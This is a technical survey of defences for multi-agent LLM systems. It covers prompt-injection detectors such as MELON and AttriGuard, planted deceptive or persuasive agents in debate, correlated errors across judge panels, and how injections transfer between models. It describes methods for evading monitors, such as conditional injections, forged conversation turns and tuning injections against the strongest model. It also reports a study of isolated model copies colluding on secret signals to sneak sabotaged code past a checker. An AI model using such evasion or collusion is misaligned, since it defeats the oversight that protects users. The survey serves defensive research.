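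MELON treats a match as evidence of an attack, so comparison errors have different effects than they do in a vote. A matching rule that is too strict misses attacks, and one that is too loose blocks legitimate actions.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office agents that pairs 97 user tasks with malicious tasks to make 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o and no defence, four kinds of fixed injection succeeded 16.06% of the time on average, and the most effective kind succeeded 51.03% of the time. MELON reduced these rates to 0.24% and 0.95%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 66 of the 97 user tasks with MELON, compared with 78 without it. MELON's second run roughly doubles the cost of model calls, but it can take place at the same time as the first.

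MELON checks only tool calls. Of 66 attacks it missed in one set of tests, 48 worked through the text of the agent's reply, for instance by persuading the user to buy something expensive.

The paper also describes a provable version, which repeats the second run with n different neutral requests and averages the similarity scores. If the average score is expected to be μ for a given kind of action and the alarm threshold is θ, the chance of an error is at most

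exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With 100 requests and a gap of 0.2 between θ and μ, the bound is about 0.03%. The formula requires independent scores, but all the runs use the same model and read the same documents. It also requires malicious actions to have an expected score above the threshold, and the attacker writes the text that determines that score. The bound therefore does not cover an attacker who finds text that has a different effect when the user's request is missing.

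### AttriGuard: weakening the documents

He and colleagues keep the user's request and weaken the documents instead. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard does the following:

1. Another model rewrites the tool results to make them less commanding. It turns structured data into plain sentences, and changes "You should send the report" into a statement that the text recommends sending the report. A stronger setting also tones down reasons, such as a claim that a payment is necessary to complete the task.
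2. The agent runs again with the same request and the same past actions, but with the rewritten results.
3. If the call appears again, the program carries out the original version. If it does not, the program blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

AttriGuard decides whether a call has appeared again by comparing the tool names and then the exact inputs. If only the inputs differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's request. Requiring an exact match reduced task completion from 70.59% to 64.71% in tests with GPT-4.1-mini. Acting only on the rewritten results reduced it to 61.76%, because rewriting can remove details that the agent needs.

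He and colleagues also used AgentDojo, but removed 62 of its 944 attack cases, either because the attack needed no tool call or because the user had told the agent to follow untrusted content. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with attack success averaged over four fixed attacks. CaMeL, in the third row, makes its plan before it reads any outside data:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success | Time per task |
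|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 11.5 s |
| MELON | 54.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% | 16.6 s |
| CaMeL | 38.0% | 42.5% | 0% | 165.5 s |
| AttriGuard | 67.4% | 52.3% | 0% | 32.4 s |

AttriGuard raised task completion when there was no attack, which is surprising for a defence that can only block actions. One possible reason is that it also tells the agent to issue independent tool calls together. With Llama-3.3-70B, completion fell from 59.8% to 54.4%, and attack success fell from 15.5% to 0%. With both models, an agent using AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended one.

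With Llama, attacks succeeded against MELON 10.5% of the time in this test, compared with 1.3% in Zhu and colleagues' original MELON experiments.

Long tasks are a problem for AttriGuard because every legitimate call has to pass the second run. If the test wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate calls, a task with 18 calls would have about a 17% chance of at least one false block. In He and colleagues' tests, completion fell most on travel tasks with Llama, by roughly 20%. Some of those tasks take up to 18 calls. He and colleagues suggest asking the user about suspicious calls instead of blocking them.

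### Attackers who know the defence

The fixed attacks use well-known phrases, which may be in newer models' training data. He and colleagues therefore also built an automated attacker that used details of how each defence worked and which calls it blocked to revise its text repeatedly. They allowed the attacker up to 200 attempts on each of 61 cases and ran AttriGuard at its stronger setting.

| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
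|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 82.0% |
| AttriGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 6.6% |
| AttriGuard | Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 9.8% |

With 500 attempts, the attack success rate against MELON rose to 90.2%, while the rate against AttriGuard with Gemini stayed the same. A document could get past MELON with an instruction that applies only if the user has made a particular request. MELON's second run has no such request, so it would not propose the malicious call, and MELON would find no match.

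All the successful attacks on AttriGuard aimed to make the agent visit a certain website. The rewriting had no command to weaken, because the attacker only needed to mention that the site had more information, and an agent doing research might reasonably decide to look.

AttriGuard's low rates are promising but uncertain. The 6.6% rate with Gemini comes from four successful attacks in 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. He and colleagues designed both the defence and the attack, and other teams may find better attacks. They do not call AttriGuard provably robust, and it sets no limit on how much one document can influence the agent.

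All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates without a defence are a poor guide to how often attackers can hijack the leading models of late 2026. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones, which is a reason to distrust low rates from fixed attacks on newer models too.

### Tasks that take instructions from documents

MELON and AttriGuard are designed to detect actions that a document caused, but in many ordinary tasks a document is supposed to cause the action. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a website that tells the agent to sign in by entering a code from the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool's output could not complete the sign-in.

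All nine of MELON's false alarms with GPT-4o came from such tasks, for instance a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these were real security risks, because the agent would carry out whatever the list contained. Their warning is fair, but the user asked for exactly that, and an agent that refuses fails the task. The tests by He and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty because they exclude requests that let an untrusted document fully determine the action.

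Whether an instruction is an attack can depend entirely on the user's request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the same emails with users who wanted only a summary and with users who had authorised the agent to act. If an email asks for confirmation of a contract, the agent should reply for the second group of users but not for the first.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 could not handle tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads. Existing benchmarks mostly leave such tasks out, which makes strict defences look more useful than they are. They built a benchmark called AgentPI with five kinds of these tasks and an attack on each:

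- The agent has to use a certain tool, and the attacker switches it to another.
- The agent has to copy a detail such as an account number, and the attacker changes it.
- The agent has to choose between two actions depending on a fact, and the attacker supplies a false one.
- The agent has to calculate something, such as the lowest price, and the attacker corrupts the calculation.
- The agent has to follow instructions in a file, and the attacker adds a malicious one.

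In tests with GPT-4o-mini, MELON nearly eliminated the attacks that switched tools or added instructions to a file, but made no significant difference to the other three attacks. It took 1.9 times as long as an undefended agent and used 2.1 times as many input tokens.

Suppose, for example, that a user asks the agent to pay an invoice on which an attacker has changed the account number. MELON's second run has no request to pay anything, so it should propose no payment, and the original payment goes ahead. AttriGuard rewrites the invoice in less commanding language but is meant to preserve its facts, including the false account number, so both runs would propose the same payment. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defences they tested check whether an action is allowed but not whether the reasoning behind it is sound.

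*ARGUS* (2026) recommends checking whether the complete chain of causes behind an action is harmless. For the changed invoice, this would mean tracing the account number back to its source and deciding whether to trust that source. Running the agent again cannot show whether the number is correct if every run reads the same invoice. A vote can help only if other documents, such as earlier invoices or the company's supplier records, contain the correct number.

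## Experiments with planted bad agents

If an attacker has changed the account number on one invoice, an agent that has read the older invoices could warn the others. Isolated agents can't share that warning and can only outvote an agent misled by the invoice. Many multi-agent systems therefore let agents debate over several rounds, in which each agent reads the others' answers and reasons and may revise its own answer. Debate can spread both corrections and attacks, and researchers have measured both effects by planting bad agents.

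### The Byzantine limit

Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way at all, including maliciously. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The classical result is that m agents can guarantee agreement only if

m ≥ 3f + 1

where f is the number of Byzantine agents, so fewer than a third may be bad. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, give the reason: in a smaller group, the bad agents can split the honest ones into two camps that settle on different values.

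Suppose two of seven agents are bad. An honest agent cannot wait for more than five opinions, counting its own, because the two bad agents may never reply. Any two sets of five share at least three agents, so at least one honest agent belongs to both sets and tells both the same thing. With six agents, two sets of four may share only the two bad agents, who can tell each set something different.

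The limit applies when bad agents can send different messages to different recipients, messages may arrive late, and the group has no trusted coordinator. In the voting schemes described so far, one trusted program collects the votes and announces the result, so the honest agents cannot end up with different results, and the margin rule applies instead.

The limit also concerns whether agents agree, not whether their verdict is true. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found an example in their own protocol. Eight honest agents voted 5 to 3 that the evidence for a claim was insufficient. Two Byzantine agents then joined the minority, which tied the vote at 5 to 5. The published tie-breaking rule favoured the minority's verdict, so the protocol certified it even though only two of the ten agents were bad. The researchers fixed this by requiring a lead of at least one vote.

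### Two results that seem to conflict

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to agree on a number between 0 and 50, with no number better than any other. Each honest agent started with a random number. In every round, all the agents announced a number, justified it, and voted on whether to stop. A run succeeded if at least two thirds of the agents voted to stop within 50 rounds and all the honest agents then held the same number, one that an honest agent had started with.

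Eight honest agents, all running the open model Qwen3-14B, shared a group with one to four agents instructed to prevent agreement. A single bad agent was enough to make agreement collapse. When the group failed, it almost always ran out of time rather than settling on an invalid number.

In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested groups of seven agents in which six were "malicious", three times the classical limit of two. The groups still answered 70% to 90% of maths problems correctly, depending on which agents could read which others' answers.

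The difference between the tasks probably explains these results. An honest agent can check the answer to a maths problem by working it out, so it has a reason to reject what the majority says. It can't check an arbitrary number, because 17 is as correct as 30.

The details only partly fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues' six "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran the stronger GPT-4o-mini. All seven were told to be helpful and solve the problem, and the "malicious" ones did not try to deceive anyone. Before any discussion, 63% to 71% of the agents' answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have been right 57% to 67% of the time, so a plain vote would probably have solved many of the problems too. The researchers also used only ten problems, which they had chosen to separate strong models from weak ones.

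A second set of ten questions was a better test of a bad majority. The questions sounded dangerous but were harmless, such as how to kill someone in a video game, so the right response was to answer them. Only 23% to 34% of the first responses were right. The agents then discussed the questions in a star-shaped network, where all the others read the central agent's answers. After discussion, the group was right on 90% of the questions when the honest agent was at the centre, but on only 10% when a weaker agent was. Discussion can therefore overturn a wrong majority, at least when no agent in the majority is lying.

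Even without an attacker, Berdoz and colleagues' groups of agents reached valid agreement in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Warning the agents that bad ones might exist cut the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

In the version of the prompt with the warning, honest agents also read that *all* agents must propose the same value, although the rules required this only of the honest ones. An agent that took this literally would keep waiting for the bad agent to agree, which may explain many of the timeouts. The bad agents could not send different messages to different recipients, so everyone saw the same list of proposals. A fixed rule, such as taking the median, would therefore have made the honest agents agree after one round, though not always on a number that one of them had started with.

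### Whether a checkable answer protects the group

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, tested both kinds of task with similar groups. Each group had three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B and one insider trained to persuade them. In the number game, agreement fell from 46% to 14%. Having a right answer gave the honest agents little protection in debates on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell from 69% to 25%.

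The final vote in these debates counted only the three honest agents, so the insider could do damage only by persuading them. It could not have changed the result of a vote on their first answers. Ju and colleagues largely removed the effect by training the honest agents to keep the answers they would have given without an attack. This training might also make agents ignore good corrections.

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found honest agents much harder to persuade. Each group had five agents, up to three of them bad, and a separate model, the orchestrator, read all the final answers and evidence and made the decision. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. When three GPT-4o agents colluded on the same wrong answer, the group got wrong 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. A plain vote would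 have got 100% of them wrong, because the three colluding agents would have outvoted the other two.

Stronger models did even better, with rates of 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.28% (two of 61 questions) for GPT-6 Astra. Three bad agents also did less harm when each chose its own wrong answer (a rate of 11.3% for GPT-4o) than when they colluded.

The two studies' results probably differ for two reasons. Ju and colleagues trained their insider to persuade, while Liu and colleagues only gave their bad agents instructions, and a model with 9 billion parameters is less able to check a difficult answer than GPT-4o. So a checkable answer seems to help only if the honest agents can check it, and even then a skilled persuader can reduce the benefit. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in logic puzzles without an attacker. Agents that began in a correct majority ended up right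 more than 97% of the time, but pressure from a wrong majority made agents less likely to correct errors, and models differed clearly in how well they resisted it.

### Rules for deciding whom to believe

Zheng and colleagues also proposed a rule that gives confident agents more influence. Each agent states its confidence from 0 to 1 and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties. One agent that claims a confidence of 1 therefore beats six agents that claim 0.95. In consensus sampling, by contrast, an answer is not accepted just because one model gives it a high probability.

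In another version, the program estimates confidence from the models' internal states. In a test on ten maths problems with one Llama 3.1 agent and six weaker Llama 3 agents, only the Llama 3.1 agent was right at the start, but the group chose the right answer every time. This method could help an operator who runs all the models and worries about honest mistakes. It is less useful when agents belong to strangers, who can report false internal states.

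Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, compared the rule with their own when a bad agent always claims a confidence of 1. Their rule adapts an older method for networks of sensors or robots, in which each member discards the most extreme values it receives. In their version, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself and ignores the confidence they claim. It discards up to F of the answers that score lower than its own, then revises its answer after reading the rest.

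The network also needs enough links that information still spreads after every agent has discarded F messages. Seven agents that can all talk to one another can use F = 3. The table gives results for such groups, with accuracy measured by a majority vote of the honest agents after six rounds:

| Questions | Strong honest agents | Weak honest agents | Bad agents | First answers of the strong agents | Confidence rule | Discarding low scores |
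|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 4 | 4 GPT-4o-mini | 2 GPT-3.5-turbo | 1 | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| Common sense | 4 GPT-5 | 2 GPT-4o | 1 | 83–85% | 17% | 83% |
| AIME 2025 | 4 Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 2 Qwen3-4B | 1 | 74–78% | 0% | 77% |
| HMMT-25 | 4 GPT-5.6 Sol | none | 3 | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The objection to self-reported confidence is clearly right. One liar was enough to ruin the group, even when the honest agents ran GPT-5.

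Discarding low scores prevented the collapse, but the group did no better than one strong agent answering alone. In the last row, all four honest agents solved every problem before the discussion. The correct answer would have won a plain vote on those first answers 4 to 3 every time, so the discussion reduced accuracy from 100% to 93%, and it took 91 model calls per question instead of seven. Lee and colleagues tested only one attack, in which the bad agents were easy to spot because they repeated answers to unrelated questions.

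*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which up to nine isolated agents, running small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, each write an answer. Other agents, running larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores using the geometric median, which RAGSentinel also uses, and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

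On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, DecentLLMs was right 71% of the time. Jo and Park estimated 64% and 50% for two systems that vote on a leader's proposal. Rather than running them, they assumed the group would accept the answer ranked a third or half of the way down the list. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision regardless of how many agents were bad, whereas the delay in the leader-based designs grew with each bad leader.

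In one worked example, eight honest evaluators scored answers alongside a growing number of bad evaluators, which gave full marks to a planted answer and zero to all the others. The system still chose an honest answer with six bad evaluators but chose the planted one with seven, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered the bad ones. Taking the median limits how far bad scores can move the result, but honest scores vary too, and a small shift can change which answer comes first. Even the honest evaluators ranked one wrong answer above a right one.

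An evaluator in DecentLLMs reads all the answers in one prompt, and so does an agent that scores its neighbours in Lee and colleagues' system. An injection copied into one answer would therefore reach every evaluator. An honest majority of evaluators would not prevent this, though neither team tested such an attack.

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, a system that judges sources instead of answers. Several agents validate where documents come from, and a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items, scores each source's credibility. This could help when one attacker controls many documents, provided the attacker cannot first obtain a good score.

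### One deceptive agent among seven

In a mixture of agents, one layer of models passes its answers to the next, and a final model writes the response. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, planted a deceptive agent in a mixture with two layers of three models and a final model. On a test of general requests, Llama 3.1 70B alone beat a reference model 38.1% of the time, and the mixture beat it 49.2% of the time. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, the mixture's rate fell to 37.9%, so it no longer improved on the single model.

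The damage was greater in a reading test where each agent saw only part of a story and the final model saw none of it. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 44%, close to the 38% that the final model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored by guessing without the story. Dividing the text made the group more vulnerable because no agent could contradict a lie about a passage it had not read. Wolf and colleagues found that removing the deceptive agent and its part of the story raised accuracy by 45 points, so the false argument did far more harm than the missing text.

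They tried four defences in the reading test:

| Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Tell the final model which answers resemble each other | 55% |
| Run the final model on every subset of the three answers, then vote | 61% |
| Run it on every subset, discard the smaller group of similar results, and combine the rest | 80% |
| Discard the smaller group of similar answers before the final model reads them | 82% |

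On the general requests, the last two defences fully restored the win rate, to about 50%. Both rely on the honest answers being similar to one another and in the majority. If most answers were deceptive, the defences would remove the honest ones.

The vote did poorly because its voters were not isolated. The deceptive answer is in four of the seven non-empty subsets of the three answers, so one bad agent could influence most of the votes.

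### Discussion compared with isolated votes

Most of these experiments compare an attacked group with the same group when nobody attacks, so they don't show whether the agents would have done better without communicating. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They gave a false passage to one, two or three members of a three-agent group, then had the group either debate or vote without any contact. None of the agents was malicious. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on common sense, factual questions and moral judgements.

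With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the isolated vote. On moral judgements it was 7 to 12 points worse for all three models when the debate ended in a vote. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better, or up to 29 points when the last speaker's answer became the group's answer. But giving one agent the last word is risky, because agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer 24% to 62% of the time when it spoke last and at most 17% of the time when it spoke first. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, about ten times as many as the vote.

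The theory gives little reason to expect more from debate when there is no attack. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models each agent as updating its belief by counting its neighbours' answers. Under this assumption, the agents' average accuracy is a martingale, meaning its expected value stays the same from one round to the next. Debate can then help only if agents do something better than counting, such as finding a mistake in an argument. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) tested debate with two families of models and measured a gain of about one percentage point over a vote on the first answers, but the agents also became more likely to be wrong together.

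Two cases from Liu and colleagues show a benefit and a drawback of isolation. In the first, a user asked a group of five agents to update an address and do nothing else. An injection in a shared file led them to an old bill with a payment request. Two agents initially recommended paying it. After the debate, all five did, and the system sent the money. A single agent with the same files had updated only the address, and a vote on the five initial proposals would have rejected the payment 3 to 2. Across all the workspace tasks, debate made the attacks worse on 11 of 12 measures.

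In the second case, three of the five agents had retrieved forged documents that gave "Clarke" as the answer to a factual question. The other two had clean documents and correctly answered "Clauser". A majority vote among isolated agents would have chosen Clarke, but the orchestrator compared the evidence behind the answers and chose Clauser.

No vote can recover the right answer in the second case, so an operator who expects most of the documents to be bad has a reason to let a model compare the evidence. But that model has to read text from every agent, including those that an attacker controls. When Liu and colleagues put malicious instructions into the orchestrator's own prompt, the attack succeeded every time.

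## How often separate models fail together

Isolation stops agents from persuading one another, but it does not make their mistakes independent. Two models that never communicate may have learned the same misconception from the same web pages. A vote can correct a mistake only if most voters don't share it, so voting is less useful when the voters often go wrong on the same questions.

### The jury theorem and the effective number of votes

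The classic argument for voting is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, then adding voters makes the majority more accurate, approaching certainty. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine, and 98% with 25. When each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate.

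Without independence, the gain can disappear. Nine voters who always make the same mistakes are no more accurate than one.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers had proposed running several programs written from one specification and taking a majority vote on their outputs. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs for the same missile-defence problem, then ran them on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independence predicts. Some inputs were harder to handle correctly than others, so programs written separately still failed on the same ones.

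Studies of language models often express shared errors as an effective number of votes. For each question, a model scores 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation r between two models' scores is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If k voters have an average correlation of r, then

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If one score has variance σ², the average of k independent scores has variance σ²/k. A correlation of r between each pair of scores multiplies this by 1 + (k − 1)r. The effective number of votes is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance.

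For nine voters with an average correlation of 0.39, the denominator is 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.12, so together they carry as much information as 9 / 4.12 = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more voters raises this number toward a limit of 1/r, about 2.6.

### Nine models with about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 questions from each of four sets. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two chatbot answers. For the first three sets, 100 people had labelled each question, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli also estimated how accurate a majority vote would have been if the same models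 had erred independently.

| Questions | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first three sets, the vote scored 8 to 22 percentage points below independent voting. It did no better than the best single model, but an operator would need questions with known answers to identify that model.

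All nine models gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. An agent that makes a payment whenever nine models agree would therefore be taking a much larger risk than you would expect from nine independent checks.

Ambiguous questions do not seem to explain the result, although many of the sentence questions are ambiguous and some "errors" may be defensible readings that most people did not share. On the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and the RewardBench questions have fixed answers. The estimate for independent voting allows for some questions being harder than others, but it measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. Questions that are hard only for models would therefore count as shared error,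 though this hardly matters to an operator because the vote is wrong either way.

Weighting the votes helped little, and no weighting can recover the right answer when all the voters are wrong. Kohli tried weighting each model by its accuracy and using Dawid-Skene, a method that estimates each voter's typical mistakes from the votes alone. The best result closed 11% of the gap to independent voting, and on MNLI Dawid-Skene did worse than a plain majority. A third method, which gives less weight to models with correlated errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

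### Stronger models share more of their errors

Most of Kohli's models are now old, but newer and better ones seem to be even less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.41 independent votes. A majority vote was right 93% of the time, compared with about 98% if the errors had been independent.

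Using models from different companies did not help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between top models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Kohli found a similar pattern, with the three highest correlations all between models from different companies.

Hossain and colleagues did not identify the cause. Accurate models may get all the easy questions right, so their remaining errors are concentrated on the same hard ones. Wrong reference answers could also contribute, because accurate models would all be marked wrong on those questions. When a model is wrong only 8% of the time, even a few wrong reference answers could account for much of the correlation. Hossain and colleagues found that random errors in the reference answers had a small effect, but they tested this on their panel of weaker models.

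Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent. Six strong models had 1.88 effective votes, and adding five small open models, which were right only about 66% of the time, raised this to 3.83. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for just GPT, Claude and Grok. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and the three models scored 68.0%.

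More effective votes do not always mean better decisions. Eleven coin tosses count as eleven effective votes, but their majority is right only half the time. The effective number of votes can also rise while a panel becomes less accurate. Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers to up to 20% of the questions to simulate a weakness shared by some of the judges. As they changed more answers, the correlation between votes fell and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, they were right 90% of the time with 5% of the answers changed and only 79% of the time with 20% changed.

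*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about ten points better than the average one, so although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, it would have helped an operator who did not know which model to trust.

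They also note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the models collectively knew the answers. That is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

### When every model reads the same poisoned text

All these errors arose without an attacker. If every member of a panel reads the same document, an attacker who poisons it might control most of the votes with one injection. How often this happens depends on how well injections transfer between models.

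*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same 630 combinations of task and injection, using copies of sites such as Gmail and Amazon. Each injection was meant to make the agent click a button or link that led to the attacker's website. The injections succeeded 80 times against GPT-5, 128 times against Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 273 times against DeepSeek-R1.

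Of the 80 attacks that worked on GPT-5, 90% also worked on Claude and 89% on DeepSeek. At least 63 must have worked on all three, compared with about seven if the models failed independently. The correlation between GPT-5's and Claude's failures is about 0.66, so the two models together had only 1.2 effective votes against these attacks.

Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. Only 26% of the injections that worked on DeepSeek also worked on GPT-5. An attacker who wants to compromise every model in a panel should therefore design injections against the most robust one.

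Attacks in a public competition showed the same asymmetry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers 272,000 attempts against 13 models and a rerun of 2,679 successful ones on 15 models. Among the rerun attacks, the 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, worked on Opus. Participants broke nine models with minor variations of one template, in which they told the agent that it was in a simulation with a special control panel. Participants could reuse ideas across models, so these rates may overstate how well an attack transfers when its author has seen only one model.

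Most attacks do not transfer between models, but the few that do tend to transfer widely. *CounterSteer* (2026) reports on a competition in which successful email injections worked 14.3% of the time when competitors sent them to a second model behind the same defence. In the same paper, 1,537 successful injections from the competition were replayed on two models that the competitors had never targeted. About 7% worked on each model, and 62 worked on both, compared with the eight expected if the two models failed independently. Nearly all the successes used forged conversation turns or tool calls, which make the attacker's text look as if it came from the user or the system.

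Attackers can also tune their text. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), selected pages optimised against one small agent compromised two others 84% to 95% of the time. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against GPT-5.6 Terra and then used it successfully on six other models. The attacking model writes new injections, so the result does not show that a single text would compromise all the models at once. But it suggests that using several models is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can practise.

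### Panels of judges

Panels of models that grade other models' answers are a common case of many models reading the same text. Some judges fail even when that text contains no command. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that large Llama and Qwen models falsely approved answers consisting only of "Thought process:" 60% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet were also susceptible to such empty answers.

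Stronger judges now resist crude attempts to fool them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) added to wrong answers a note claiming that someone had verified them. The accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku as a judge rose from 74.6% to 88.1%, apparently because it treated the note as evidence against the answer. The note fooled a Qwen judge with 4 billion parameters 77.3% of the time. The choice of models for a panel can therefore matter more than their number.

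*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports the most direct test of a panel. An automated attack that revised its text over up to 1,000 queries changed Gemma-3-4B's verdict 73.8% of the time. Against a majority vote of different models, the attack succeeded 39.4% of the time with three models, 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven. In preliminary tests, panels of models from one family helped less.

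This is a real improvement, but it is measured against the most vulnerable judge. The same attack succeeded 42.9% of the time against Claude 3 Opus alone, so a panel of three resisted it about as well as one robust model. The jury theorem does not explain the improvement, because if seven independent judges were each right only 26% of the time under attack, as Gemma was, their majority would be right about 8% of the time. Maloyan suggests that a text tailored to one model transfers only partly to the others. If so, an attacker who tuned the text against the whole panel would probably succeed more often.

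A panel can be worse than its best member. On Dziemian and colleagues' collected attacks, Qwen3 VL failed 53% of the time, Nova 1 Premier 51% and Claude Opus 4.5 only 2.5%. If Qwen's and Nova's failures were independent, both would fail on 27% of the attacks and outvote Opus, which is about ten times Opus's own failure rate. Failures usually overlap more than this, so the real rate would probably be higher.

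### When the documents are divided

When the documents are divided among instances, a payload reaches only the instances that read it. The margin proof already assumes that all of those instances vote for the attacker, so even an injection that works on every model can do no more damage than the proof allows.

Correlated errors still matter because they affect the vote before the attack. Suppose 20 instances each read a clean report and each is right 75% of the time. On average 15 votes are right, whatever the correlation. If the errors are independent, the number of right votes has a standard deviation of 1.9, so a 10 to 10 tie is 2.6 standard deviations below the average and is rare. If the errors have a correlation of 0.39, the standard deviation is 5.6 and a tie is only 0.9 standard deviations below the average, so small margins and wrong majorities are much more common.

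The true correlation between errors is unknown for a panel whose instances read different reports. Kohli, Hossain and Manrique each gave every model in their tests the same question. Instances with different reports would share fewer errors if the reports caused the errors, but copies of one model share every weakness that comes from training.

The division also has to cover everything an attacker can write. All 20 instances read the same question, which may contain outside text such as the supplier's name or the reference on an invoice. An attacker who hides an injection in the supplier's name would reach all 20 instances, and the margin proof would no longer apply. The operator could replace such fields with neutral labels before starting the instances.

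### Collusion without messages

Correlated models fail together by accident. Models could also fail together by coordinating, and isolation blocks only the most obvious way to coordinate.

Copies of a model might coordinate without communicating by correctly guessing what the others will do. Järviniemi tested this in *Subversion via Focal Points* (2025). Two isolated instances of Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote instructions, one for a model that writes programs and the other for a model that checks them. Their goal was to get one sabotaged program past the checker while it still caught every other sabotaged program, which required them to choose the same secret signal independently. They usually chose different signals and failed, but they sometimes succeeded with signals that were not obvious. Coordinating on a vote should be much easier, since every instance that wants a payment to go through only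 has to answer "approve".

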